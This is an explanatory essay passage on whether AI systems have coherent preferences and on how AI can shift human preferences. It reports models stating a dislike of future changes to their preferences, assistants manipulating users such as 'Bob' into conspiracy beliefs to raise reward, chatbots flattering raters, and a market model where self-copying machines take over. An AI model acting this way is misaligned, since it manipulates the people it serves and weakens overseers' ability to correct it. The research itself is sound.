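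These results support transitivity better than completeness. Mazeika and colleagues take growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a format that allows only "A" or "B" has no answer for outcomes the model cannot compare. When a choice is close, some models always pick the option labelled A, whichever outcome that is. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50 per cent chance for each outcome. The fitted utilities then predict choices better, so Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as indifference. An inability to compare the outcomes could produce the same pattern. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, as in the example of the pyramids and the panda, would help to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

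An agent can rank its options consistently at one moment and still be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. The larger the model, the better its answers fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the weight on a payoff falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Such discounting can produce the reversals that Strotz described, in which an agent plans to wait for a larger payoff and then takes a smaller one sooner. The experiment did not follow models over time, so it cannot show whether they would abandon their plans.

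Omohundro's chess robot resists being given a new goal because it judges the change by its current goal. Mazeika and colleagues looked for something similar in AI models by adding outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models ranked these outcomes lower the more strongly they held the preference. The models only stated this dislike of change, and the researchers point out that the result does not show them actively resisting it.

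Researchers easily changed a small model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, with backgrounds drawn from census data, and trained the model on the assembly's answers to about 10,000 questions. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Preferences that a developer can change this way are endogenous to training, even if they look stable between training runs.

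### The same question in an essay and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether two models' rankings changed when they translated the question, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long extracts of computer code before it. The rankings hardly changed. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, however, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined research that uses surveys to measure which culture's values a model shares, and found serious problems with its assumption that the results reflect the model and not the design of the survey.

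*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how context affects models' choices, with more than 1.2 million choices collected from five models. The researchers asked some questions directly and others within a writing task, where the model had to produce a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which was more democratic and which had "better vibes".

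Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each trait across every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. They differed in 31 per cent even on the two traits with factual answers, democracy and life expectancy. All five models ranked poorer countries relatively higher in vlogs and richer ones relatively higher when the question stood alone. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore overstate how much the models favour rich countries in their other work.

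A second experiment covered 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model that ranked one category of outcome above another generally did so in every context. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were much less stable, typically changing by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. For example, a model that treated ten lives in one region as equal to one in another might treat 25 as equal to one when writing something else. Mazeika and colleagues had used such rates to reach their most alarming conclusions, including that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States.

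An economist could restore a single ranking by treating "France wins in a school essay" and "France wins in a vlog" as different outcomes. The same method removed Jack's circular preferences, and here too it would mean that nothing could count as a change of preference. A simpler explanation for some of the shifts is that the model may be predicting what a vlogger would say, since a vlog script is written in the voice of the person who will read it out.

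### When the model has to do the work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because hypothetical choices have no consequences for a model. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. They were more likely to choose the smaller number for tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Their preferences were also more consistent, which confirms the main finding of Mazeika and colleagues with newer models and real tasks.

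The models also chose which of two questions to answer. Other things equal, they chose a question about one time in seven if an honest answer to it would be unwelcome. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of text they wrote when told to write whatever they liked. Wang and colleagues call this leisure-seeking, but it could also mean that models favour the text they are most likely to produce anyway.

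Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, and have no obvious reason to make them avoid real estate tasks. If that is right, developers discover these preferences after training and have much less control over them than Conitzer's designers need.

In economic theory, an agent works harder for an outcome it ranks higher. The evidence that this holds for language models is mixed. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than its stated preferences do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), however, describes a gap between measured utility and behaviour, citing earlier work in which models' preferences matched the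 advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. A utility function can thus summarise a model's choices in one setting, but predicting its behaviour in another requires evidence from that setting.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 for a theory in which agents develop their beliefs and goals over time. Expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but an agent has to represent both with the same concepts, so a new concept can change both. Someone who sets out to protect a wilderness, and then learns that people farmed it for centuries, has to rethink what they were trying to protect. Ngo also wants the theory to explain how larger agents form as coalitions of smaller ones. Such a theory would fit a system that acquires its goals in training better than the fixed-preference agent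 does, but it is still a direction for research and does not yet yield predictions as definite as those of expected utility theory.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

AI systems also affect the preferences of the people who use them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reviews some of the evidence. In one experiment, people who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy question moved towards that side. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Both experiments measured opinions and beliefs, so they do not establish that AI changes what people fundamentally want, but people's choices also depend on their beliefs.

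Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this situation. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system takes an action a, which together with the current state s determines how likely each next state is. A reward function then scores the step. Carroll and colleagues added θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The probability of what comes next is

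T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), and the same step can score differently for different values of θ.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first objects to conspiracy theories and scores each showing −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. Suppose there are ten steps and doing nothing always scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 + 9 × 100, or 800, if Bob judges each step by his views at the time. The total is −1,000 by his original views and 1,000 by his final views.

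No plan is best by both sets of views, so someone has to decide which set counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | How it judges each step | Score for always showing Bob the material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's views at that step | 800 | Can reward unwanted influence |
| Final reward | By the views the person ends with | 1,000 | Ignores all earlier objections |
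| Initial reward | By the views the person starts with | −1,000 | Can lock those views in |
| Natural shifts | By the views the person would have had without the system | −1,000 | Cannot aim for views better than those |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current views, but the system may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current views, looking one step ahead | −100 for the first step | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
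| Privileged reward | By one set of views that the designer selects | −1,000 or 1,000 | Someone must select it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible set of views must rate the plan at least as good as inaction | Not allowed | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because people click according to their tastes at that moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles final reward, because the raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can score well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the match is loose in both cases.

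Planning further ahead can make the problem worse or better. With Bob, the gain from changing him exceeds the initial loss only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward. In a simple class of cases where a change in the person is irreversible, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it can earn a higher average reward afterwards than it could without the change. But a system that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and ignores the later loss of the user's trust.

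Using a person's initial views does not always protect those views either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, although he will hate the life once he has it. The assistant will then keep pushing him to write poetry, because only his original ambition counts.

Most people will side with the original Bob, partly because conspiracy theories are false. The same numbers could describe a pupil who dislikes piano practice at first and later loves it, and then many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right objective. This is von Weizsäcker's comparability problem, except that an AI system is now choosing which self the person becomes. Von Weizsäcker would not count Bob's change as an improvement,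 because the original Bob would refuse the first step. That rule protects Bob less against a system that can lead him to the same preferences through many small steps, each of which he welcomes.

### An assistant that remembers who you were

Tomašev and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that an assistant might hold people to their old values. In their model, V is a person's position on some value, M is the assistant's estimate of it, and E is the position that would best suit present circumstances. At each step, experience moves the person towards E by w(E − V), and the assistant's influence moves them towards M by α(M − V). The assistant also updates its estimate by λ(V − M).

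Leave out friends and chance, which the full model includes, and suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v. In the long run, M trails V by v/λ, so the person trails E by

v(1 + α/λ)/w.

If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, a person without an assistant stays 0.1 behind. With an assistant that influences them strongly (α = 0.3) and learns slowly (λ = 0.1), they fall 0.4 behind. If the assistant learns three times as fast, the gap shrinks to 0.2.

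In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values. They may therefore keep relying on it while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. But the model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best, and counts any distance from them as a loss. Someone who rightly resists a bad social norm would count as slow to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that such resistance can be a moral duty, but their equations cannot represent it.

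Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the idea of governing change further in *Constructive Alignment*. They want developers to stop treating preferences as a fixed target and to regulate how AI systems influence the way preferences develop. They consider a path of development good if people endorse it on reflection, it rests on accurate beliefs and it stays within limits on manipulation. These requirements rule out Bob's conversion, which rests on false beliefs. They help less with Derek, because he may fully understand what a poet's life is like and still want it now and hate it later.

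### "Born with their preference profiles"

Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute and the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan trace such difficulties to the theories that AI developers borrowed. In a draft statement, they complain that microeconomics, game theory and welfare economics describe individuals "supposedly born with their preference profiles" and leave no place for the shared norms and values that form those preferences.

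*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) raises two objections to describing people by preferences alone. The first is that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. A person's wish for meaningful contact with others is measured as "engagement" in a recommender system, as daily active users in the company's reports and as quarterly revenue in the stock market. None of these measures distinguishes someone who scrolls compulsively from someone who is getting what they want.

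Their second objection is that a ranking contains no reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful content and another does the opposite, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that the other could answer. Similarly, a list of preferences before and after the abolition of slavery would record a change without showing that it was progress.

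Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would constrain what can count as a value, much as a grammar constrains what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values to hold. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not simply the longest possible life. They admit that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The approach also requires a way to decide which wants are values and which are addictions or passing fads. People disagree about that, so the charge of paternalism against Elster, Sen and Nussbaum applies here too.

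Their second objection is also weaker against some extensions of the standard theory. Dietrich and List derived preferences from the properties that motivate a person, so their model contains reasons of a kind, although it provides no way to judge whether the reasons are good. Edelman and Zhi Xuan themselves suggest extending existing theories this way as an alternative to starting over.

Research on AI alignment often seems to use preferences as a substitute for values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. However, they found the papers by looking for work that cited four influential publications, all about training on human feedback or closely related to it, so their sample may contain more research based on preferences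 than the field as a whole.

### Markets full of agents

If AI systems buy and sell for people, the preferences those systems acquire will also affect prices. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shoppers to bring markets closer to Arrow and Debreu's model in some ways, because they can compare more offers than a person has time for. But an AI shopper may misunderstand what its owner wants and buy the wrong goods. If enough AI shoppers make similar mistakes, prices will no longer reflect what people want.

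The second problem disappears if each buyer is small and the buyers' mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. If half the shoppers bought slightly too much tea and half slightly too little, the price would hardly change. But it is hard to assume that mistakes are independent when many people rely on a few AI models. If all the shoppers used the same model and it favoured one brand, the price would change.

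People might also choose their agents' preferences strategically. Suppose Rosa and Sam send AI agents to divide £100. If Rosa's agent would rather walk away than accept less than £60, and Sam's agent knows this, Rosa will probably get £60. Sam has the same reason to build a stubborn agent. If both do, there is no deal and both get nothing. Hadfield and Koh call this a preference selection game and warn that it could become a race to the bottom. Arrow and Debreu's theorem takes preferences as given, so it doesn't cover a contest to choose them.

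Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than intended, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. In every stable equilibrium, these machines take over, all production goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is deliberately simple and the result is extreme, but the efficiency theorem fails in it without anyone being mistaken about their own preferences.

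### An efficiency theorem with conditions on autonomy

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what it would take for the efficiency theorem to hold in such an economy. Perrier makes each person's welfare depend on their goods, their rights and the institutions around them. An AI system can be a tool, a delegate that acts for someone, or an entity whose own welfare counts. Alongside the usual assumptions about markets, the new theorem requires five things:

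- Before trade begins, there is a settled answer to whose welfare counts.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- A delegate either shares its owner's objective or faces a correction that leads it to choose as its owner would.
- Nobody can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for this or institutions govern it.
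- Every exchange takes account of where a product came from, its quality, who is liable for it and whether any AI involved is aligned.

The proof is then Arrow and Debreu's, with priced rights counted as goods. If every AI system is a tool, rights do not vary, and buyers can verify everything, the theorem reduces to the original. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, the market outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

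Perrier also derives a limit on how much value an owner can lose by using a poor delegate. The delegate's error on a bundle is the score it gives minus the bundle's true value to the owner, measured on a common scale. Suppose the best affordable bundle is worth 10 to the owner and the delegate scores it at 7, while another affordable bundle is worth 5 and the delegate scores it at 8. The delegate buys the second bundle and the owner loses 5. This loss cannot exceed the difference between the two errors, which is 3 − (−3), or 6. In general, if the delegate's scores are never wrong by more than 3, the owner cannot lose more than 6.

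The condition on manipulation raises the problem that von Weizsäcker illustrated with his measuring rod, but does not solve it. Perrier suggests that a charge equal to the harm could correct for manipulation, as a pollution tax does for smoke. To set the charge for showing Bob conspiracy theories, a regulator must know whether seeing them harms him by 100 or benefits him by 100, and that depends on whether the regulator uses Bob's preferences from before or after he saw them. Perrier's welfare functions take the answer as given, so someone must decide which influences count as manipulation before the theorem can apply.

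### The case for keeping the objective fixed

Fixed objectives have practical advantages, some of which their critics acknowledge. Edelman and Zhi Xuan call the standard theories parsimonious and mathematically powerful. An explicit target also lets outsiders check whether a system meets it. Mazeika and colleagues reported that retraining raised a model's agreement with simulated citizens to 90.6 per cent. They could attribute the rise to retraining because the citizens' answers stayed the same during the measurement. If the answers had also changed, the same figure could have meant that the model had persuaded the citizens.

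If people can revise the standard an AI system is held to, the system may be able to manipulate their revisions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. An assistant that keeps to the first instruction may frustrate her, but anyone can check from its records whether it followed that instruction. An assistant that accepts revisions must judge whether she has really changed her mind. If it is rewarded more for satisfying her, it also has an incentive to soothe her worries about her health until she changes it. Parfit's nobleman protected himself from a similar change by making his wife promise to ignore his later requests.

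The defence is strongest where the objective is narrow and the person can foresee how they might be led astray. It is weaker for a general assistant that someone uses for decades, because over that time they will have good reasons to change their mind about many things. The assistant would resist those considered changes just as it would resist manipulated ones.

One compromise is to accept only preference changes that would have happened without the system, as the natural-shifts objective does. That would let Alice revise her instruction after talking to her doctor, but not after the assistant had soothed her worries. To apply it, a developer needs to know what Alice would have wanted had she never used the assistant. A trial that gives the assistant to only some people could estimate this for the average user, but not for Alice herself. Once nearly everyone uses such assistants, few people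 will be left for comparison.
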